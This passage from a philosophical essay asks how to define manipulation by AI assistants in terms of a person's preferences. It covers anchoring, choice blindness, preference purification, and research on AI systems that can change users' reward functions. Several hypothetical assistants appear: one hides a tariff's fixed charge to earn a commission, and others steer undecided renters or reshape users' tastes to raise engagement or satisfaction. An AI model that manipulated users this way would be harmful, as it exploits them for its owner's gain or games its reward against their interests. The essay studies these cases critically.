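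The 2003 result now looks doubtful at face value. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026) analysed 2,601 results on anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just considered to pull their estimates towards it. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations and remains large after correction for publication bias, but it shrinks or vanishes when the number is random and when people have money at stake. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka had already noted in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) that anchors reliably affect factual estimates, while experiments on what people would pay had given inconsistent results, including a failed direct replication of the 2003 experiment. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested.

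This pattern weakens the case for the strong claim that people make up values from nothing. An asking rent of £1,400 may raise what Ruth is willing to pay, but it is also evidence of what flats cost. Random anchors, such as her social security number, test the claim better because they carry no information about rents.

### Defending the option one rejected

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap straight away in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% even counting everything they said afterwards. Some gave reasons that could only apply to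 the face in front of them, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

People who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed each of them the wrong picture eight times. They objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils also widened at the swaps whether or not they objected. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people object more often when the experimenter seems unreliable.

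A second experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* used faces, as the original study had. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, so some choice blindness for faces may be real, although people are also bad at remembering strangers' faces. Participants' comments about the photographs support the moderate claim. One participant who accepted the wrong picture, and later remembered the swap, said that choosing between the two had been "a 50:50 decision".

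People can also hold their opinions loosely. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested choice blindness before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In downtown Buenos Aires, trained magicians secretly changed some of people's answers about twelve political issues and asked them to justify some of the changed answers. The 56 participants noticed 40% of the changes they had to justify, and noticed more on issues where they held stronger views. The magicians then added up the altered answers to convince participants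 that they favoured the other candidate. No participant who had named a candidate switched. Among the 3,106 people who finished the online survey, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, but the difference was not significant. An earlier experiment in Sweden did shift voting intentions. The Argentine election was highly polarised, and some participants said that strong feelings ruled out voting for the other side.

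### What experience settles

Voters have had years to make up their minds, but Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences develop when people start with almost none. They chose annoying noises, a subject on which nobody has much experience. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and participants believed the points would determine most of their pay.

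The 84 students began in one of four groups. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third chose from pairs in which one noise was clearly the better deal, and the last chose from pairs with real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences became stable fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In further studies, both making a choice and repeating it increased stability. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the idea of constructed preferences describes newcomers fairly well, while the economists' idea of settled preferences fits experienced buyers. Their example is a parent who has owned a heavy pushchair and knows the next one has to be light.

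Practice at buying can also make a seller's prices more stable. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* cites work by the economist John List, who found that the gap between selling and buying prices can shrink for sellers who also regularly consider buying similar goods.

The experienced parent may have created her preference by choosing, rather than discovered one she already had. If her first choice was arbitrary, a stable preference could have grown from an accident. But she has the preference by the time she buys the second pushchair, so a salesman who talks her into another heavy one leads her away from something she already wanted, however that preference began.

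### Which choices have a true preference

The weak claim is right for some choices. Infante and colleagues give the example of electricity suppliers who sell exactly the same product under different tariffs. Many customers fail to pick the cheapest because they misread a complicated price list, not because they have constructed a preference for paying more. The weak claim also holds when one option is clearly better in every respect, and it usually holds for familiar favourites and long-held commitments. When experimenters swapped familiar brands of chocolate, for instance, children noticed about 85% of the time.

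Slovic applies the constructive view to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, surgical treatments and homes. The moderate claim fits these choices best. The snack experiment suggests that finding two options about equally appealing matters at least as much as being unfamiliar with them, since people can know both options thoroughly and still choose based on their appetite at the moment.

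The strong claim has the least support. It is most plausible for questions people don't normally face, such as how much they would pay to protect a wetland. Slovic and two colleagues argued that people who design such surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Even here, people prefer clean water to dirty water before they take the survey, though they have not put a dollar value on that preference.

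Premise 2 therefore holds for finely balanced choices, and Ruth's is one of them. It wouldn't hold if one of the flats were damp and three hours from her office, since she already prefers dry walls and shorter journeys. As with the casino bets, researchers usually pick closely matched options, so the experiments can't show how many everyday choices are finely balanced. But a good assistant also picks closely matched options when it narrows two hundred listings to the two or three that suit her about equally well.

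## Recovering a true preference by removing mistakes

Ruth may have had no ranking of the two flats when her conversation with the assistant began, but there could still be a fact about which one she would choose if she made no mistakes. Economists came to this idea because they usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if the preferences change with how someone asks about them. Many economists respond by treating the inconsistencies as errors and trying to work out what the person would have preferred without them. Infante and colleagues, who criticize this approach, follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling it *preference purification*.

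The best-known version of this approach comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They think people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. If we take what someone would choose under those four conditions as their true preference, an influence is manipulative only if it leads them away from that choice.

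Correcting people's mistakes is appealing partly because the standard seems to come from the people themselves. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and correcting their mistakes looks like a way to do that. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate, by contrast, overrides what the child wants, since the child enjoys chocolate and is not confused about it.

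### Identical electricity

The proposal works well for customers who misread complicated electricity tariffs. Suppose a household uses 3,000 units a year, and an AI assistant offers it the same electricity on two tariffs:

- Tariff 1 costs 25p a unit plus a fixed charge of £100 a year, which comes to £850.
- Tariff 2 costs 22p a unit plus a fixed charge of £250 a year, which comes to £910.

The assistant's owner earns a commission on Tariff 2, so the assistant leads with the price per unit and puts the fixed charge behind a link. A customer who signs up pays £60 a year more for no benefit. She had probably never compared these tariffs before, but she would almost certainly choose the cheaper one if she read everything and worked out the total. The assistant has led her away from her true preference in the purified sense.

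This case is easy because we can rank the tariffs by total cost, whatever the customer thinks of them. Infante and colleagues point out that we have no similar way to rank an apple against a Mars bar, or a coffee mug against a sum of money.

### Correcting the weights

When options differ in several respects, someone who wants to purify a preference has to decide how much each respect should count. Infante and colleagues discuss a model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer in which shoppers give too much weight to whichever features stand out. In the model, each shopper also has constant weights that express what the features are really worth to her, and an economist who observes enough of her choices can calculate them. On this view, the question about Sunday breakfast inflated the weight Ruth gave to the balcony. But the question about travelling time presumably inflated the weight she gave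 to the journey, and the existence of undistorted weights is simply an assumption of the model.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a more elaborate method for cases in which a professional has to decide for a client. Their example is a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once answered a survey about risky treatments and gave conflicting answers. The doctor proceeds in three steps:

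1. She fits a psychological model to the answers. The model allows for two common patterns: people treat some differences in probability as more important than others of the same size, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains.
2. She replaces the numbers that represent those patterns with the values required by expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It values a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
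3. She chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

Infante and colleagues ask where the patient went wrong. The survey told him the probabilities, and he would have repeated them correctly if asked, but he chose as if he had them wrong. They don't object if the doctor uses the method to get workable guidance from messy answers, which they call *regularisation*, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what he wanted all along. But a definition of manipulation needs that claim. A ranking tidied up for convenience is partly the work of whoever tidied it, so leading Ruth away from it would not necessarily lead her away from anything she wants.

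### The inner rational agent

The general objection of Infante and colleagues concerns what purification takes for granted. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Purified preferences have to be the same in every context. Otherwise the economist could remove all the errors and still have conflicting answers.
2. They also have to express the person's own judgements. Otherwise purification is a roundabout way of applying somebody else's idea of what is good for her.
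3. So purification assumes that each person could reason from her own values to a ranking of the options that holds in every context.
4. Economists have not described this reasoning. They have only listed the errors it is free from.
5. Reasoning can be sound and still leave two options unranked.
6. So a choice that changes with the context need not involve an error, and removing every error need not stop it from changing.

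Infante and colleagues call the capacity assumed in step 3 the *inner rational agent*. Step 3 treats each person as if they contained a perfectly consistent chooser, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its information and causes errors in its decisions.

Infante and colleagues doubt that a defender can identify this agent with the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later and seems to work mainly as a support for automatic thinking, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. They also argue that psychologists don't need an inner agent to explain why choices change. People give more weight to whatever they are attending to, which explains the choice of an apple and the choice of a Mars bar equally well, with no need to call either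 one a mistake.

### A perfect reasoner and a cream cake

Most of the argument depends on step 5, which Infante and colleagues defend with a thought experiment. Joe is an ordinary man in a cafeteria, a setting they borrow from Sunstein and Thaler. He takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is more prominent on the counter, and would pay slightly more for it. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a supercomputer's memory and access to every published fact. In all other respects, including his feelings, he is the same as Joe. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner would still be more likely to take the cake when it was at the front.

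SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He knows that its place on the counter doesn't make it more valuable. If he concluded that the fruit was better, he would have the self-control to take it. But suppose his values don't settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he has to eat something. Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that inclination. If they are right, he can be free of all four of Thaler and Sunstein's limitations and still choose whatever is at the front.

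If a truly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by making up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. Nobody could work out that ranking from Joe's values, and it would be strange to say that it was what Joe had wanted all along.

Infante and colleagues stipulate in their example that a person's values do not settle the choice, so they have not proved that this ever happens. But purification requires values to settle every choice to which someone wants to apply it, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that values do.

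They also describe a real person who tried to purify his own preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage helped to develop expected utility theory, and then found that he violated it when he considered these choices:

- *Choice 1:* $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- *Choice 2:* an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

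Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. To resolve the conflict, he imagined a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 matter. Both choices come down to whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, switched to the 11% chance of $500,000 in the second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error.

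He could also have become consistent by keeping his answer to the second choice and taking the gamble in the first. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his train of thought led to the only correct answer. If an AI adviser had guided him through a different one, he might have ended up equally consistent and satisfied, but with the opposite preferences.

### Joe in front of the mirror

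Hausman agrees that people don't have inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, set out his argument and reply to it. Hausman imagines that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. He argues that we can infer from this that Joe would prefer fruit if he were thinking clearly, without supposing that someone inside Joe has weighed everything up.

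Infante and colleagues respond by adding to the story. Their Joe values his health, but he also values small pleasures, and he thinks there are times to stick to resolutions and times to be spontaneous. In front of the mirror he looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria he is hungry, and he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Both regrets are sincere, so to call only the cake a mistake we would have to decide that Joe's true self is the one at the mirror. Asking Joe may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when we ask.

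Hausman also suggests testing people's preferences in conditions free from bias. The casino bets show why this is difficult, since neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

Hausman's version of Joe still seems possible, however. Some people regret their binges in every context, even while they are eating. Because their judgement stays the same, it is reasonable to speak of a true preference for fruit, and a chatbot that talked them into cake would be leading them away from it.

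### Putting attitudes in order

Another defence of purification replaces the idea of correct reasoning with *structural rationality*, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she formed them. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to take the fruit, and intends to take the cake, his attitudes conflict. His purified preferences are those he would have if we removed the conflict and changed as little else as possible. This account doesn't require an inner agent who already had those preferences.

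This approach runs into difficulty when several repairs are equally small. Joe could give up the cake, or he could keep the cake and give up his intention to stay healthy. A defender can break the tie with general knowledge about what is good for people, which usually includes health. That may be reasonable for an economist who treats preferences as evidence of people's welfare. It is less suitable for defining manipulation, because premise 1 is about what Joe prefers, and the tie-breaker is an outsider's view of what is good for him. It would also settle every tie in favour of an assistant that always steered people towards the healthier option.

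Ruth's case is harder still. She likes balconies and dislikes trains, and these attitudes don't clash. Structural rationality may require her to settle on one ranking of the flats and keep to it, but it doesn't determine which ranking she should choose.

Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences may themselves depend on context, but thinks economists can still use them. On this view, economists should find out why a particular choice varies, because the reason determines whether correcting it is permissible. For example, Ruth might choose the large flat after the breakfast question because the question made her forget the train, or because it reminded her how much she enjoys her Sundays. Only forgetting the train is a plausible candidate for correction. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice because, if query theory is right, one question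 can have both effects.

In *The view from manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2024) propose focusing on a person's ability to confront the different judgements she makes in different contexts, rather than on which judgement is right. An assistant could help Ruth do this by going through the flats in both orders and showing her that her answer changed.

### From preferences to desires

Sugden, a critic of purification, concluded in a 2018 book that economists should stop ranking outcomes by people's preferences and instead ask whether people have more options. That test doesn't help in Ruth's case, because the breakfast script leaves both flats available. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks Sugden's criticisms pose a dilemma for purification but don't justify such a radical step.

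If purified preferences are already in a person's mind, then someone whose choices change with the context must sometimes be acting against her own better judgement, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she wouldn't. Most context effects are not like this, and Ruth has no sense of giving in. But if purified preferences are only those she would have in better circumstances, they may have little to do with her. Someone who already knew everything ever published might have no desire to read, but it would be absurd to conclude that an ordinary person doesn't really want to.

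Thoma judges choices against the desires from which people construct their preferences. Ruth may have had no ranking of the flats, but she already wanted short journeys and pleasant Sundays. A choice that serves those desires badly can therefore be a mistake by her own standards. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman had used a version of premise 2 against purification, arguing that if preferences don't exist before a choice, there is nothing to judge the choice against. Thoma replies that this would follow only if preferences were the only attitudes that could serve as a standard.

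The answer works when a person's desires favour one option, but they may not. In *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026), the example is again a renter choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one that is closer to nature but has a long commute. She might prefer the small flat after a miserable journey and the large one after seeing beautiful landscapes on the estate agent's wall. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that the renter ought to settle on one precise ranking. It is a fallacy to infer that there is a particular ranking she ought to settle on, because the theory of rational choice and her own desires may both fail to pick one out.

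Thoma thinks it is more realistic that, over a whole range of sizes, such a renter's desires leave open whether she should prefer the small flat. If she were exactly indifferent, it would hardly matter which way someone steered her, but making the small flat slightly larger would then be enough to decide the matter. Anyone who settles the preference for her is likely to use their own values. Thoma observes that discussions of nudging tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier option.

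### Rankings that hold in every frame

Thoma favours a method that leaves such gaps unfilled. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define what is better for a person directly from her choices, without asking what preferences lie behind them. They separate the options from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the order in which she hears about the options or which one is the default. To tell an option's features from the conditions of choice, they ask what would change if someone else made the decision for her. The flat would still have its balcony, but Ruth would no longer have heard about breakfast first.

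Their central rule is that A is better than B for a person if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, the rule ranks neither above the other, and they recommend that we "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

Suppose Ruth's assistant now has three flats at the same rent:

- Flat A has a second bedroom and a balcony and is ten minutes' walk from her office.
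- Flat B is the small one, also ten minutes' walk away.
- Flat C is the large one, with a second bedroom and a balcony, fifty minutes away by train.

Her ranking depends partly on how the conversation starts:

| Opening question | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long are you willing to travel? | A | B | C |
| Where would you like to have breakfast? | A | C | B |

Flat A beats B and C in both frames, so it is better for her than either. B and C swap places between frames, so she has no ranking between them. If the assistant gets her to take B when she could have had A, it has steered her against her own ranking. Once A is gone, steering her from B to C or from C to B doesn't go against any ranking she has.

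The resulting ranking is partial, but it can't contain a cycle. Suppose A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Given all three options, Ruth couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But she has to choose something, so at least one of those comparisons must be false.

Thoma's account of desires helps explain why this standard is sensible. If Ruth chooses the same option in every frame, her desires probably favour it, but if her choice changes with the frame and she has misunderstood nothing, her desires probably don't determine which option she prefers.

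### Which choices to leave out

In this example, if Ruth chose A over B under all conditions, nobody could steer her from A to B. So if the assistant succeeded, she must choose B in at least one situation where A is available. If that situation counts, she doesn't always choose A over B, and the verdict against the assistant no longer follows.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest dealing with this by excluding some situations, such as those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". Economists can reasonably do that when measuring welfare, but it doesn't work for defining manipulation, because choosing which situations to exclude requires already knowing which ones are manipulative.

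Bernheim later proposed a test that avoids the circle. According to Thoma, a choice is a mistake under this test if the person understood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her and would otherwise have chosen something else. Suppose the assistant's summary includes bills in the rent for A but not for B, so that A looks £150 a month more expensive, although the listings on Ruth's screen show that the totals are equal. If she takes B for that reason, her choice is a mistake, and we can exclude it without first deciding whether the summary was manipulative. She still chooses A over B in every remaining situation, so the assistant has led her away from what she prefers. Read literally, the test misses a lie that Ruth can't check, because her understanding of the flats then fits all the information she has. But we could easily extend the test to cover false information.

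Pressure is a harder case. Suppose the assistant keeps bringing up B until Ruth gets tired and gives in, even though she knows A is better. She has misunderstood nothing, so her choice counts by Bernheim's test, and it removes the ranking of A over B that would have been grounds for condemning the assistant. Thaler and Sunstein's condition of complete self-control might restore those grounds, but only if we can say what Ruth would have chosen with complete self-control. That is easy when one flat is as good as A and much harder when the choice is between B and C.

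Bernheim and Rangel considered and rejected the idea of asking someone like Ruth which way of choosing she trusts and excluding the others. Her answer would be another choice, which may also depend on how someone presents it, and giving it special authority would need a further justification. Adding more situations can only reduce the number of comparisons that hold in all of them.

A persuasive AI assistant can try far more framings than a letting agent, and may find one in which Ruth takes B over A without being misinformed about anything. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, that one framing means A was not unambiguously better for her. An assistant that is better at finding such framings therefore has fewer unambiguous rankings it could violate.

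Even without that problem, the repaired definition treats the two commission cases very differently. It covers the assistant that hides the fixed charge for electricity and the one that makes flat A look more expensive than it is. It doesn't cover the company with the breakfast script, as long as the company uses the script only on undecided tenants. Those tenants may have all the facts and reason perfectly well whichever question comes first, so the script need not lead them away from a purified preference.

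## Judging influence by preferences before, after or without the AI

A definition based on mistakes can't catch the breakfast script. AI researchers have mostly tried a different repair. They leave a person's preferences uncorrected and compare the ones she has at different times, or would have had if events had gone differently. That gives three possible baselines:

- *Earlier preferences:* what she wanted before the system influenced her.
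- *Later preferences:* what she wants afterwards.
- *Preferences without the system:* what she would have come to want if the system had not been involved.

A person's preferences before, after and without an AI's influence can conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

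### An hour in the evening

Suppose Ruth has moved into her flat and has a free hour each evening. She can take an online Italian course, watch a feed of short videos, or do nothing in particular. Her assistant can steer her towards the course or the feed, or leave her alone. If it leaves her alone, her preferences stay as they are, but otherwise her tastes follow her habits. The table shows what an evening of each is worth to her:

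| Ruth's preferences | Course | Feed | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| After the assistant steers her to the feed | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After the assistant steers her to the course | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Ruth was undecided about the flats. Here she has a clear ranking at every point, but it depends on what the assistant has done.

Ruth's earlier preferences favour the course, which she values at 4, over doing nothing in particular at 3 and the feed at 2. Her satisfaction at the end favours the feed, because her evenings are then worth 8 to her instead of 7. A cautious designer might let the assistant steer her only if the result is at least as good as leaving her alone by all three sets of preferences: those she has at the start, after the course and after the feed. This rules out the feed, which she values less than doing nothing in particular both at the start and after the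 course. It also rules out the course, which she would value at only 1 if she came to love the feed, so the assistant has to leave her alone.

### Preferences that the system can change

The standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions is the Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions that lead from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can now change both the world (s) and the person:

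(sₜ, θₜ) and action aₜ → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so Ruth scores the same evening differently depending on her state of mind. To score a series of evenings, a designer adds up the rewards, but first has to decide which θ to use. The designer can score every evening by her initial preferences (θ₀), score every evening by her final preferences (the final θ), or score each evening by the preferences she has that evening (θₜ).

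Including θ in the model lets the system predict how it will change Ruth, but doesn't determine whose scores should count. Ruth's evenings are *normatively ambiguous*, which is Carroll and colleagues' term for cases where no way of acting is best according to every set of preferences the person could reach.

Scoring each evening by the preferences of the moment may look like a fair compromise, but its verdict depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the first evening changes Ruth's tastes and they then stay put. Over *n* evenings, the totals are:

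Feed: 2 + 8(n − 1)

Course: 4 + 7(n − 1)

The course is ahead after one or two evenings, the totals are equal after three, and the feed is ahead from the fourth onwards. A system that plans a week ahead would therefore steer her to the feed. Planning over shorter periods wouldn't always prevent bad influence, because some of it brings immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, which was one reason YouTube looked into longer planning horizons.

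We also can't tell from the numbers which change is for the better. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can seem sinister or benign depending on the story told about it. Suppose the activity that starts at 2 and rises to 8 is playing the violin, which Ruth finds tedious until she gets good at it, and the other is a quiz app. Only the labels in the table have changed, but many people would now want the assistant to steer her towards the violin.

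### Holding people to what they wanted before

The most obvious way to make premise 1 precise is to judge influence by the person's earlier preferences, since the system can't have tampered with preferences that existed before its influence. But a system that keeps serving those preferences may keep the person from outgrowing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even though he was bound to question them eventually.

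Serving someone's earlier preferences can also mean turning them into someone who dislikes the result. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant talks him into becoming one, he will come to dislike being a poet. If we judge the assistant by Derek's original ambition, it should make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

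Treating every change from a person's starting point as harmful also has absurd results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news recommender, which would count as harmful for changing its users' beliefs by keeping them informed.

People also change their answers when no AI is steering them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients, while others varied more or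 less at random. The researchers ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, and think the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or reflected new values. Using the first session's answers as a fixed baseline would treat both kinds of change the same way.

For the choice of flats, earlier preferences are no help at all, because Ruth had no ranking of the two before the conversation.

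### Letting the later self decide

Later preferences are informed by experience. Someone who has spent a month learning Italian knows more about what it is like than someone who has only read the course description. But a system that has to satisfy only later preferences can do so by changing them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, he wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, but afterwards he wants to see them all the time. If only his final evaluation counts, the system does best by converting him.

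This baseline is especially lenient towards anyone who steers undecided people. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Ruth would therefore probably approve of the large flat after the question about breakfast, and of the small one after the question about travelling time. The company could cite her satisfaction to defend either script.

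It also matters how long after the conversation preferences are measured. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some of them first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any values. In a questionnaire straight afterwards, these participants gave personal interests more priority relative to social ones than a control group did (d = 0.37 to 0.51). By the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. If a conversation about flats has a similar effect, Ruth's "later preferences" could differ between the moment she signs the lease and the same evening, when she would still be bound by it.

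### When every set of preferences has a veto

The cautious rule that left Ruth's assistant with nothing to do is a version of one that Carroll and colleagues propose. A policy, meaning a system's rule for choosing actions, is *unambiguously desirable* if it meets this condition for every state of mind θ that the person could reach:

expected reward under R_θ from the policy ≥ expected reward under R_θ from inaction

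If several policies pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one θ without being made worse for another. The rule guarantees that no version of Ruth would rather the system had done nothing. It still allows some influence, since every version of her might agree that a change is an improvement. But often the only policy that passes is to do nothing, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

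Bernheim and Rangel's rule for ranking options also relies on unanimity, but disagreement gives an assistant more freedom to steer, whereas under Carroll and colleagues' rule it forbids steering. An assistant therefore gains freedom under Bernheim and Rangel's rule by finding more ways to change Ruth's mind.

That makes the veto a reasonable precaution for a powerful system but a poor definition of manipulation. An assistant that openly recommended Italian to a willing Ruth would count as manipulative because she would object if she came to love the feed, even though that may never happen. The verdict also depends heavily on what inaction is worth. If an idle evening were worth 1 to her instead of 3, every version of Ruth would accept both the course and the feed, so the rule would permit either.

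### Life without the assistant

Comparing an influence with inaction is also a common way to define harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this to preferences requires estimating how they would have developed without the system.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call these developments *natural preference shifts*. They approximate them by asking how users' preferences would change if a recommender showed them random content. They argue that a recommender which stays close to natural shifts is unlikely to do much damage, so larger departures deserve investigation, but they don't claim that natural shifts are good. In their experiment with simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term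 engagement pushed preferences towards a single point. It scored 35% worse on their measure than a short-sighted recommender, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for departing from natural shifts. Their model used records of past interactions to learn how preferences change, but it relied on an assumption about how users choose content given their current preferences.

A designer can also build the baseline into the system's objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. Left alone, Ruth would go on valuing the feed at 2, so the assistant scores only 2 for showing it to her, however much she comes to love it. The assistant therefore has no incentive to make her love the feed, though it might still do so as a side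 effect. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method only where preferences are sturdy enough to withstand unintended influence. They compare such preferences to a puzzle box, which survives careless handling but comes apart under the right pressure.

Using the preferences people would have had without the AI as the baseline allows for change, which using their earlier preferences does not, but it ignores whether the change is for the better. Suppose Ruth's friends send her so many clips that she would have come to love the feed even without the assistant. An assistant that got her interested in Italian would then lead her away from the baseline, while one that delivered the feed would be consistent with it. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination.

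It is also hard to specify what "without the system" means. For a social media feed, the alternative might be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and Carroll and colleagues note in their paper on manipulation that choosing between these involves a hidden value judgement. Without her assistant, Ruth might have used another company's chatbot, or a listings site that puts the landlords who pay it most at the top. The control group in Rahman and colleagues' experiment read fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the same three AI models. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of conversation, but the experiment therefore compared one kind of AI influence with another. As people get more of their news, advice and entertainment through AI, there will be fewer examples of life without it to use for comparison.

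Even if we knew exactly what Ruth would have chosen without the assistant, we might not learn much about what she wanted. If she would have taken the small flat only because a website listed it first, an assistant that steered her to the large one changed the outcome without overriding anything she cared about. Goodin's putative will has the same weakness.

### What behaviour can't reveal

The numbers in the table of Ruth's preferences were assumed. Carroll and colleagues likewise assume that each reward function is known, though they admit that in practice the system would have to learn them. The usual method is to infer them from people's behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't be enough.

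They describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the *planner* p, which includes all her biases and weaknesses as well as her good sense, turns what she wants into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose Ruth watches the feed every evening. She may prefer the feed and be acting rationally. She may prefer the course and reliably do the worst thing by her own standards. Or she may have no preferences about it and follow a fixed routine. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour.

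This is always possible because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces Ruth's actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Observing her more doesn't help, because this proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that the absurd theories are very simple by this measure. If a realistic account of Ruth's wants and weaknesses fits her behaviour, so does one that reverses both, so that she wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The reversed account is almost as short, because it only adds two minus signs. Other absurd accounts are probably shorter than the realistic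 one, which has to specify how tired she gets by evening and how much she overrates the next video. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

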